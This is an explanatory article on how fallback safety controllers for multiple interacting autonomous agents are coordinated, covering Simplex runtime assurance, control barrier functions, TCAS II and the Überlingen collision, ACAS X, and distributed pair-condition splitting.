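# Coordinating fallback interventions across many interacting autonomous agents

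## What is a fallback, and why is it harder to choose one in company?

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Designers often give such an agent a fallback, which is a simple, trusted action or controller that takes over when the agent's normal behaviour may become unsafe. For example, driverless cars brake, drones hover or climb, and warehouse robots stop and call an operator. Aircraft also have fallbacks, as does automatic equipment such as the electronics that run a small power grid. Software agents can have them too. Some of these agents are built on language models, which are AI systems that generate text and, with access to other programs, can run commands or send messages. Their fallback may be to pause, or to ask a person before continuing.

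Engineers worked out the basic theory for a single agent in surroundings that do not react to it. The theory needs extending when many agents share airspace, a road or a computer system, because whether one agent's fallback is safe then depends on what the others do. For example, two drones that swerve to avoid each other can still collide if they swerve to the same side.

The theory of fallbacks for a single agent is called runtime assurance, which means checking an untrusted controller while it runs and replacing or adjusting its actions when they threaten safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.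 An automatic system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The untrusted controller was a human, but this makes no difference to the method because it depends only on where the aircraft is going and whether a pull-up would still save it.

### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Lui Sha explained the thinking behind it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its parts. An advanced controller runs the system in normal conditions and can be as complicated as its designers like, even if nobody can prove it safe. A baseline controller does less, but engineers have certified it beforehand. A decision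 module, also certified, watches the state of the system and hands control to the baseline controller when the system is about to leave the region where that controller can keep it safe. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, treats Simplex as a general recipe for combining two algorithms so that the result has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting method they have verified and a fast one they cannot verify. They give the fast program a time limit and let it rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or alter them. Checking whether the list is in order is quick. If the fast program finishes late or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct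 and usually arrives quickly.

No quick test shows whether a command for steering an aircraft is the right one, so Sha uses an easier test of whether the system would still be within its stability margin after the command. The decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the rest through. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal controller is elaborate software written for that aeroplane, while its secondary controller is based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aeroplane within the range of flight that the secondary one can stabilise.

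The arrangement depends on its parts being independent. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a safety check can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map.

Timing is the other difficulty. The decision module must switch early enough for the fallback to work, but if it switches too early and too often, people stop putting up with it. The F-16's designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Based on tests with pilots, they set the system to intervene about a second and a half before it would be too late. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

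A system with a fallback also needs a rule for switching back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" systems, which return control as soon as the danger signal clears, from "latched" ones, which hold the fallback until a separate condition is met, such as a reset by a human supervisor. An unlatched system can switch rapidly back and forth between controllers. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses two thresholds to avoid this. The baseline controller takes over when the safety margin is smaller than the most it could shrink in one control step, and the advanced controller returns only when the margin exceeds several times that amount.

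### A car and a wall

A recoverable state is one from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. A system can be in an unrecoverable state before it crashes. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

For a car heading straight at a wall, the recoverable states have a formula. Let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest braking available. The car needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop, so the state is recoverable when

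$$h = 2ad - v^2 \ge 0.$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. A Simplex decision module would leave the driver in control until just before the car had only that distance left, and then apply the brakes in full.

A control barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a number $h$, computed from the state, that is nonnegative when the state is safe and whose rate of decrease the controller must limit. In its simplest form the rule is that $h$ may fall no faster than a set multiple of itself:

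$$\dot h \ge -\gamma h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Far from danger $h$ is large and may drop quickly. As it shrinks, so does the permitted rate of fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. A quantity that obeys this rule never declines faster than exponential decay, so it never becomes negative. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the general definition, in which any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero can replace $\gamma h$. The definition also requires that some available action satisfies the rule in every safe state. Without that requirement the rule could demand braking that the car does not have.

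The car's $h$ passes the test. If $u$ is its acceleration towards the wall (negative when it brakes), a line of calculus turns the rule into

$$u \le \frac{\gamma h}{2v} - a.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 per second and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second. At 60 metres from the wall it may still accelerate at up to 6 metres per second squared, which hardly restricts it. At 36 metres it must brake at a rate of at least 3.6, and at 25 metres at the full 8.

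A safety filter applies such a rule by changing the advanced controller's proposed action only as much as needed to preserve safety. Here, it picks the permitted $u$ closest to the proposed one at each instant. Wang and colleagues compare this with abrupt switching, which in principle interferes least because it waits until the edge of the safe set, but can produce jerky motion when the advanced controller keeps steering back towards it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes an intermediate scheme, used in a filter for an experimental F-16. The filter blends the commands of a human or AI operator with those of a backup controller, and the backup's share grows as the jet nears the boundary.

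Finding $h$ is hard because no general formula exists, and for a complicated machine the set of recoverable states may be too big to compute. A common alternative is to simulate the fallback. Before accepting a command, the filter predicts where the command would leave the system, runs the fallback forward from there on a model, and accepts the command if the fallback ends somewhere safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a review of three such methods, notes that they share a weakness because they assess the normal behaviour only through the backup manoeuvre. If the model of that manoeuvre leaves something out, which can easily happen when other agents are nearby, the filter's approval is unreliable.

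### A second agent

Fallbacks can interfere with one another even on a single machine. Phan and colleagues study a small wheeled rover in which one component picks destinations and another steers. When the battery runs low, the destination component's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station. This is safe only if the steering component gets the rover there within a certain energy budget. The steering component's baseline controller guarantees this but its advanced controller does not, so when the destination component switches to its fallback, it must also force the steering component to switch to its baseline controller. Phan and colleagues conclude that giving each component its own independent Simplex is inadequate when the components interact.

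Separate agents have the same problem, with less contact between them. Suppose the car in the earlier example meets a second car instead of a wall. The second car is coming the other way at the same 20 metres per second, on a road too narrow for swerving, and each car's decision module treats whatever is ahead as a wall. Each car then brakes when the gap is 25 metres, which would be correct for a wall. But each car needs 25 metres to stop, so the two together need 50. They collide while each is still moving at about 14 metres per second (51 km/h), even though both baseline controllers work perfectly.

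The correct test for a gap $D$ is $v_1^2 + v_2^2 \le 2aD$, and it is valid only if both cars brake, so recoverability is now a property of the pair. A requirement like this, which involves the actions of two agents at once, is a pair condition. Mehmood and colleagues split such conditions in half so that each agent can satisfy its own part. *Rules of the Road* (2020), a protocol for driverless cars, adds a duty not to ruin another car's backup plan, so a car's action can be unsafe even if it leaves the car's own plan intact.

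So choosing a fallback in company takes information that a lone agent could do without. *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) gives drones backup manoeuvres such as "evade, then stop". A drone flying alone needs only its own manoeuvre, but one flying with others also needs their positions, their motion and the manoeuvre each would currently use. Small physical effects matter too. The evading drone climbed in simulation, but in the flight tests it moved sideways to limit the effect of its downward airflow on the other drone.

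Even full information about positions does not settle everything. Let two identical drones meet head-on, one flying east and the other west. Each can dodge north or south. Either dodge is safe if the other drone flies straight on, so a test of one drone against an unresponsive obstacle would find no fault in it. If both dodge, the outcome depends on the combination:

| | Second drone dodges north | Second drone dodges south |
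|---|---|---|
| **First drone dodges north** | Collision | Safe |
| **First drone dodges south** | Safe | Collision |

Nothing in the situation favours one safe combination over the other. If each drone picks a side at random, they pick the same side and collide half the time. A shared preference for one side makes a collision more likely. When both drones choose north with probability $p$, they collide with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is never below one half. The probability is 82% at $p = 0.9$ and 100% if both run a program that always goes north.

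Drones that watch each other and adapt can still repeatedly choose the same altitude. Smyrnakis, Aitken and Veres (2016), in *Collision Avoidance of Two Autonomous Quadcopters*, tested this with two real drones and a choice between a high and a low altitude, which gives the same table. The drones exchanged no messages. Each used its camera to see whether the other was level with it, and every eight seconds it predicted the other's next altitude from past choices and chose the opposite one. Both started low. After two rounds, each expected the other to stay low, so both went high, and in the next round both switched again. The drones were only delayed, because they held their positions until the way was clear, but two aeroplanes approaching each other at speed could not have waited.

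Some difference between the agents, or a convention, breaks the tie. The convention "turn to your own right" works for this encounter because the eastbound drone's right is south and the westbound drone's is north. One airliner can also send another the direction of its manoeuvre over a radio link, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

Interference is the case in which fallbacks that are each safe alone produce harm when they act together. It takes five main forms:

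- Fallbacks collide, as when both drones dodge north.
- They cancel each other out, as when both quadcopters changed altitude and ended up level again.
- They block each other: *Avoiding Deadlocks Is Not Enough* (2024) analyses two aeroplanes that both turn to avoid each other and get stuck flying in parallel.
- They overload a shared resource, such as the one human operator whom fifty stopped robots call at once.
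- They trigger further fallbacks, as when one car's emergency stop forces the cars behind it to brake.

A minimum-distance rule deals with the first of these but can leave the rest unsolved. Singletary and colleagues report that simple backup controllers, which bring a drone to a halt, can leave drones in deadlock, where every agent is safe but none can make progress. *Rules of the Road* notes that its safety guarantee would hold even if all the cars stopped for ever. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore asks developers to publish how often robots reach each step of its fallback sequence (stop, back up, replan, then call a human operator), as well as how often they crash.

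## How do two airliners make sure that one climbs while the other descends?

Two airliners on a collision course at the same altitude have the same problem as the two drones that met head-on, except that they must choose between up and down instead of north and south. Large airliners solve it by radio, using the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II). This onboard computer works independently of air traffic control and is a last resort when controllers fail to keep two aircraft apart. When a collision is close, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction telling the pilots how to change vertical speed. The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves.

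Serious work on such systems began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to an introductory booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, engineers first concentrated on designs that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft, but these proved impractical. One major problem was that the two escape manoeuvres had to be compatible, which required a reliable link between the aircraft. The US Congress made TCAS II compulsory after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. The current standard, version 7.1, dates from 2008.

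### From a closing gap to an advisory

TCAS queries nearby aircraft through their transponders, which are radios that can reply with the aircraft's altitude. It calculates the distance from the delay of each reply, and the closing speed from successive replies. It gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

The main trigger is the time left until the two aircraft are closest. TCAS estimates this as

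$$\tau = \frac{r}{c},$$

where $r$ is the distance between the aircraft and $c$ is the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Two aircraft 7 nautical miles (13 km) apart and closing at 720 knots have a $\tau$ of 35 seconds. TCAS also divides the difference in altitude by the vertical closing speed, and it normally issues an advisory only when both times are below a threshold. Aircraft on nearly parallel courses could drift together without $\tau$ ever becoming small, so a fixed minimum distance applies as well, and a fixed altitude difference covers aircraft that are already almost level with each other.

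The thresholds depend on altitude:

| Own altitude (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds) | Resolution advisory (seconds) | Vertical separation sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 | None | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000 to 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 600 |
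| Above 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 700 |

The traffic advisory comes first, warning the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare. They must not manoeuvre in response to it. If the danger persists, the resolution advisory follows about 10 to 15 seconds later.

TCAS then chooses the advisory's sense, which is either up or down. It projects the other aircraft's path to the point of closest approach and calculates two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending. Both calculations assume that the pilot responds within five seconds and that the aircraft accelerates at a quarter of g until it reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS selects the sense that gives more vertical separation, unless that manoeuvre would take the aircraft through the other's altitude. In that case, it selects the opposite sense, provided that this achieves the separation in the last column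 of the table.

TCAS then chooses the strength of the advisory. It generally picks the mildest instruction that achieves the required separation, which may be only "do not descend". Version 7 announced several of these mild instructions as "adjust vertical speed, adjust". The correct response was always to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off", even where a smaller change would have been enough.

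### The message that rules out half the choices

Each aircraft could do everything described so far alone, but then both could make the same calculation and choose to climb. To prevent this, once TCAS has chosen a sense, it sends the other aircraft a message every second for as long as the advisory lasts, limiting which advisories the other aircraft can choose. If one aircraft has chosen to climb, the other is restricted to downward advisories, and its TCAS decides only how strong its advisory should be.

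Before choosing a sense, each TCAS checks whether such a message has arrived. If one has, it selects the opposite sense. If none has, it chooses based on the geometry, as it would against an aircraft without TCAS. In most encounters, one computer detects the threat slightly before the other, so its choice determines the sense for both aircraft.

Occasionally both aircraft detect the conflict at once and choose the same sense before either receives the other's message. The two drones could not break this tie, but the airliners can because each has a Mode S address, a unique number in its transponder's messages. The aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice and the other keeps its own. The addresses are unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, but the rule works because they differ and both aircraft apply it.

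The choice may also turn out badly later, for example if one aircraft manoeuvres unexpectedly. TCAS can then strengthen the advisory, raising the required rate from 1,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, or reverse it. Both aircraft must reverse together, so only the one with the lower address can start a reversal, and the other then follows. The rules allow one such reversal per encounter. A pilot can change direction only a few times in 30 seconds, and two computers that kept reacting to each other's corrections could repeat the behaviour of the two quadcopters.

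Encounters with several aircraft are harder because TCAS has to find a single advisory, or a combination, that gives adequate separation from every threat. An aircraft with one threat above it and another below might get "do not climb" and "do not descend" together, which means it should stay level. According to the FAA's booklet, the selected advisory may not provide the intended separation from all of the threats. The messages between aircraft settle which way each pair should go, but they cannot ensure that there is enough room.

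The predicted separation also depends on the pilot responding as the calculation expects, and on the other aircraft not manoeuvring in a way that defeats the advisory. FAA safety studies found that TCAS would cause some near-collisions, but that the total with TCAS would be less than a tenth of the total without it.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died, 69 of them in the Tupolev. Both aircraft had TCAS II version 7, the predecessor of 7.1. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the events almost second by second from the flight recorders, radio traffic, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS.

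The aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing courses, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for both. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller was moving between two workstations to deal with a delayed Airbus landing at Friedrichshafen. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich.

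| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Pilot begins to descend; advisory: "climb, climb" | Advisory: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Crew switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | Copilot points out the "climb" advisory; the instructor in command answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
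| 30 | Pilot pulls back on the control column, and the descent stops steepening | |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 27 | Pilot pushes the column forward again; the descent soon exceeds 2,000 feet per minute | |
| 22 | | Advisory: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | Advisory: "increase climb" | |
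| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Up to this point, the equipment worked as designed. In the 14 seconds between the two kinds of advisory, the gap shrank from 9.94 to 7.11 nautical miles, a closing speed of about 730 knots. That makes $\tau$ 35 seconds at the moment of the resolution advisories, exactly the threshold for that altitude. The resolution advisories told one crew to climb and the other to descend. A pilot who responds on time and settles at 1,500 feet per minute covers about 700 feet in 35 seconds, so the aircraft should have passed about 1,400 feet apart. Switzerland's comments on the investigation, in the appendices that open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, cite a simulation showing that the first advisories would have ensured safe separation if both crews had followed them accurately.

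The same arithmetic shows how much worse a contrary manoeuvre is than none. Had the Tupolev stayed level, the Boeing's descent alone would have put roughly 700 feet between them. Instead, the Tupolev's crew also descended, at almost the same rate, and eight seconds before the collision the two aircraft's altitudes differed by less than 100 feet.

The Tupolev's crew did not do this carelessly. They had been discussing the other aircraft for more than a minute when the controller responsible for separating them from it gave an urgent order. They began to carry it out in the same second that the "climb" advisory sounded. The controller then told them that the traffic was to their right, at two o'clock, when it was to their left. Nobody in the cockpit could see that the Boeing had received the opposite advisory and was already acting on it.

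### Whose instruction counts

Guidance published before the accident was inconsistent on what a crew should do when a controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS advisory. The Tupolev's flight manual described the correct execution of controllers' instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional instrument, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but also instructed pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with their clearance. The Boeing's operator had trained its crew on US guidance, which the investigators considered clear. The two crews' procedures were workable separately but produced the collision when combined. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a training account of the accident, the investigators concluded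 that each crew had followed the procedures it was trained to use.

The BFU argued that the advisory must have the highest priority. An advisory appears only when the other means of separation have failed or are not working well enough, and by then there may be no time to check with anyone. German aviation guidance had already given another reason in 2000, which is that TCAS may be coordinating with another aircraft without the pilot's knowledge. A controller cannot see this coordination, and instructing one aircraft changes only one side of it.

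On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization change its rules so that pilots follow advisories even against a controller's instructions (Johnson, 2004, *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*). The FAA's booklet now states without qualification that pilots must follow an advisory when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never manoeuvre against it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, held that advisories take priority over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The equipment has a matching order of priority, in which warnings about terrain and wind shear silence the TCAS announcements.

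Pilots may decline an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, but they then take responsibility for the separation. Once a crew has reported an advisory, controllers must not contradict it. While the manoeuvre lasts, they are no longer responsible for keeping standard separation between that aircraft and others.

This division of authority works only if the controller knows about the advisory. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it sounded, while the controller was on another frequency. The BFU therefore also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically. TCAS could already transmit them, but air traffic control was not yet using the link at the time of the accident.

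### Reversing when a pilot does not comply

A priority rule reduces the number of crews who manoeuvre against an advisory, but it does not help a crew when the other aircraft's crew does so anyway. The obvious remedy is to reverse both advisories, so that the Boeing would have climbed if the Tupolev was going to descend regardless.

Until version 7, TCAS could not reverse its advisories in a coordinated encounter. Its designers had assumed that pilots would comply, so they saw no reason to change the advisories once two aircraft had agreed on which would climb and which would descend. Chludzinski (2009), in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1*, a study from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, says this assumption was false. Version 7 introduced reversals partly to protect a crew that follows its advisory from one that does not.

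Both aircraft at Überlingen had version 7, but neither got a reversal, probably because of the address rule. That rule makes the initial choice reliable, but it let only the aircraft with the lower Mode S address start a reversal. This was the Tupolev, whose pilots were not following their advisory. Chludzinski describes this as a known weakness in a vertical chase, where two aircraft close to each other in altitude both climb or both descend. The address rule can stop the complying aircraft from reversing, while the computer on the other aircraft has no test for whether its own crew is obeying.

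European researchers monitoring version 7 had reported in April 2000 that the reversal logic performed poorly, more than two years before the Überlingen collision. They had also seen cases in which the logic made matters worse when both pilots complied. In a near-collision in Japan in 2001, as at Überlingen, a crew manoeuvred against its advisory. Progress was slow, partly because the US standards committee for TCAS had disbanded in 2001 and did not meet again until 2004. The FAA's booklet links the eventual change directly to the Japanese incident and to Überlingen.

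Version 7.1 adds two tests. One detects a vertical chase in which the aircraft are likely to pass very close. The other checks whether the crew of TCAS's own aircraft is complying, so that TCAS can reverse its instructions early enough to help. The crew that ignored "climb" and kept descending would then get "descend", and the crew that was descending as instructed would get "climb".

Lincoln Laboratory tested the new version on about 8.4 million simulated encounters between two aircraft. An FAA technical centre generated them from patterns recorded in US airspace, stretched the speeds and accelerations somewhat beyond normal, and timed the manoeuvres to be as awkward as possible for TCAS. A near-collision meant passing with less than 100 feet of vertical separation. Chludzinski then looked for encounters in which versions 7 and 7.1 had different outcomes:

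| Encounter | Near-collisions that version 7.1 prevented | Near-collisions that version 7.1 added |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores the advisory | 648 | 40 |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots comply | 0 | 23 |

The first row is strong evidence that the change works, with sixteen near-collisions prevented for each one added. The last row shows its drawback. In most of those 23 encounters, an aircraft climbing or descending at about 5,000 feet per minute received an advisory to go the other way. The aircraft took time to change direction, and the computer's estimate of its motion lagged behind. The computer therefore misclassified two complying aircraft as being in a vertical chase and issued an unnecessary reversal. Chludzinski did not consider this alarming, because such vertical speeds are extreme and 21 of the 23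 cases also involved a rare combination of equipment.

These counts are a poor guide to how often near-collisions happen in real traffic, because the encounters were chosen to make TCAS fail. The simulated pilots also either complied perfectly or ignored the advisory. None manoeuvred against it, as the crew of one aircraft did at Überlingen, so the test did not include the behaviour that had prompted the change, though ignoring a "climb" advisory while already descending would have a similar effect.

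Chludzinski notes that changes to the logic often improve one kind of encounter and unexpectedly make others worse. Early drafts included a further correction for encounters in which both pilots comply but a late reversal brings their aircraft together. It made results worse for compliant pilots, so the designers withdrew it. They also tried adjusting the timing of the compliance check, but that caused more problems than it solved.

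### ACAS X

This is one reason the FAA has been developing a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), since 2008. TCAS II chooses advisories using a long set of hand-written rules. ACAS X uses a numerical table that engineers compute beforehand, as AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) explains, quoting Eurocontrol. They start from a statistical model of how aircraft move and a list of outcomes to avoid, such as collisions and needless alarms, and an optimisation program then fills in the table.

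The standard method for such a problem is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of closest approach. Let $s$ be a situation, including the relative altitude, the vertical speeds and the advisory currently on display, and let $k$ be the number of seconds left. The lowest expected cost from there on is

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \Big[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, J_{k-1}(s') \Big],$$

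where $a$ is a possible advisory, $C$ is its immediate cost and $P$ is the probability that the situation becomes $s'$ a second later. A near-collision at the end has a very high cost. Issuing or reversing an advisory has a small one. In flight the computer only has to look up the situation and pick the advisory with the lowest expected cost. Engineers who dislike the resulting behaviour can change the costs or the model and compute the table again, without adding another exception to the rules. The table is still only as good as the model of what pilots and aircraft do, so a crew that manoeuvres against its advisory is a problem here too unless the model allows for it.

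ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the new system, keeps the coordination method of TCAS II because the two systems have to work alongside each other for many years. Each aircraft sends the other a message ruling out one sense, up or down, and the message is the same whether a rule or a table produced the choice. Pilots also see much the same displays and advisories as before.

ACAS X also has versions for helicopters (ACAS Xr), large uncrewed aircraft (ACAS Xu) and small uncrewed aircraft with wingspans under 50 feet (ACAS sXu). Cam Morast, a product manager at the equipment maker ACSS, told AIN that the new design was originally prompted by unpredictable traffic such as drones and helicopters, and that it can add turns to the usual climbs and descents. Turns help an aircraft that climbs poorly, but they also give two aircraft more ways to choose conflicting manoeuvres. Many balloons, gliders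 and drones carry no transponder, so Reliable Robotics plans to pair ACAS Xu with radar on its uncrewed cargo aeroplanes to detect them. Radar does not provide a way to agree a manoeuvre with such an aircraft, so the two have to rely on fixed rules about who gives way.

Deployment has taken longer than planned. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which coordinates European air traffic research, once expected airlines to start fitting ACAS Xa voluntarily between 2020 and 2023. *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed the rule changes needed to permit it. Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that EU rules now accept either ACAS Xa or version 7.1 on larger aircraft. In June 2026 AIN found that no airline was using ACAS Xa yet. US rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types, so Morast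 expects it to arrive between 2035 and 2040. ACSS plans to certify the version for large uncrewed aircraft in 2027 and the one for helicopters around 2029.

A collision near Washington in January 2025 may speed this up. An airliner and an army helicopter collided below the altitude at which TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board has recommended fitting ACAS X to existing airliners and studying whether its advisories could safely continue at lower altitudes. In November 2026 congressional negotiators agreed to require civilian aircraft to carry receivers that show pilots the traffic around them. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026) reported that the bill had still to pass and that the provisions for military aircraft remained unsettled. These receivers help pilots see each other sooner, but they issue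 no resolution advisories and so do not determine which aircraft should climb.

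## Can each agent guard only itself and still keep the whole group safe?

Two airliners exchange messages to decide which one climbs. This is practical because conflicts are rare and usually involve only two aircraft. A flock of 30 robots has 435 pairs, and each pair's situation can change several times a second. The Distributed Simplex Architecture, which Mehmood and colleagues proposed in 2020 and extended in 2022, requires no agreement between agents. Each agent runs its own Simplex and needs to know only its own state and the states of its neighbours, the agents it can sense or hear from. If every agent follows its own rules, the whole group should stay safe.

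### Halving a pair condition

Some safety conditions concern only one agent, such as staying clear of a wall or keeping a voltage within limits. Each of these conditions has a control barrier function $h_i$ that the agent can calculate by itself. Keeping a minimum distance concerns a pair of agents, so its function $h_{ij}$ depends on the states of both. Two neighbours are in a recoverable state when all of their functions are nonnegative, and the group is recoverable when every pair of neighbours is.

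The barrier rule for a pair limits the two agents' actions jointly. For the systems that Mehmood and colleagues consider, it has the form

$$P u_i + Q u_j \le b,$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the actions, $P$ and $Q$ express how much each action reduces the safety margin, and $b$ is the total reduction the pair can afford at that moment. A central controller could choose both actions together. Two separate controllers would have to negotiate, so the architecture gives each agent half of the limit:

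$$P u_i \le \tfrac{b}{2}, \qquad Q u_j \le \tfrac{b}{2}.$$

Adding the two halves gives back the original condition, so agents that each respect their own half also satisfy the pair condition.

The idea comes from work on multi-robot "barrier certificates" in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016). The paper starts with one central safety filter for all the robots, but the filter's computing and communication needs grow with the swarm. An earlier paper by the same three researchers and Borrmann (2015) had already divided responsibility equally among the robots. The 2016 paper added unequal shares for robots that differ in agility. In the simplest version, when two robots have maximum accelerations $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_j$, robot $i$ takes the fraction $\alpha_i/(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)$ of the limit.

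Wang and colleagues tested their method on three small robots that could accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and a larger one that could accelerate at only 0.5. When a small robot meets the large one, the formula assigns it 80% of the limit, so it gets most of any spare freedom to move and does most of any braking needed. The four robots had to swap places across a rectangle. The small ones turned aside while the large one kept going, and all four arrived without a collision.

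### Two robots on a line

Suppose two robots on a line must stay 1 metre apart and are now 3 metres apart, so $h = 2$ metres. To keep the arithmetic simple, let them set their speeds directly. With a rate of 1 per second, the barrier rule is $\dot h \ge -h$, so the gap may shrink at up to 2 metres per second. If $v_R$ is the rear robot's speed towards the front one, and $v_F$ is the front robot's speed back towards the rear one, then

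$$v_R + v_F \le 2, \qquad \text{which splits into} \qquad v_R \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad v_F \le 1.$$

If both robots use their full allowance, they approach each other quickly at first and then more and more slowly. They are 1.74 metres apart after one second and 1.10 metres apart after three, and they never get closer than 1 metre.

The split is stricter than necessary when the robots are not both approaching. If the front robot drives away at 1 metre per second, then $v_F = -1$ and the pair condition would let the rear robot drive at 3 metres per second. The rear robot's half of the limit still holds it to 1, so it can only keep pace with the front robot, although it could safely catch up. Giving the rear robot the entire limit would let it drive at only 2. To allow 3, the rule would have to require the front robot to keep driving away.

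The split fails if one robot does not follow it. Suppose the front robot has no guard and approaches at 2 metres per second. The rear robot's half of the condition lets it drive forwards at 1 metre per second, so the gap may shrink at 3 metres per second instead of 2. If the front robot never slows down and the rear robot uses its full allowance, the gap falls below 1 metre after 0.8 seconds and the robots touch after 1.4. By then the rear robot is backing away, but only at half a metre per second. If it had measured the front robot's speed and applied the whole pair condition, it would have stopped at once, then reversed, and kept the required 1-metre gap as long as there was room behind it.

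### Choosing an action and switching controllers

Most real robots cannot change speed instantly, so the flocking robots in the experiments use a function based on braking:

$$h_{ij} = \sqrt{4a(D-d)} - w.$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the robots, $d$ is the minimum distance allowed, $w$ is their closing speed and $a$ is the maximum acceleration of each robot. When both brake, the closing speed falls at a rate of $2a$, so they need a distance of $w^2/4a$ to stop closing. For the two cars that met on a narrow road, this gives the correct 50 metres.

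When an agent's baseline controller is in charge, it chooses the action $u_i$ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{h_i}\,\dot h_i + \sum_j \frac{1}{h_{ij}}\,\dot h_{ij},$$

where the sum runs over its neighbours. The choice must also satisfy the agent's own conditions and its half of every pair condition. In other words, the controller increases the safety margins as fast as it can, and the weights give priority to the smallest margins. A margin of 0.1 counts ten times as much as a margin of 1. The whole problem is linear in $u_i$, so a standard solver can handle it in real time. The rates $\dot h_{ij}$ also depend on what the neighbours do next. The controller does not know this, so it assumes that they will not accelerate. A wrong guess can lead to a less useful action, but the action still respects the halves.

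Unlike a safety filter, this baseline controller ignores the task. When Mehmood and colleagues left it in control of a whole flock, the robots moved out of one another's sensing range and the flock broke up. The architecture therefore has to return control to the advanced controller promptly.

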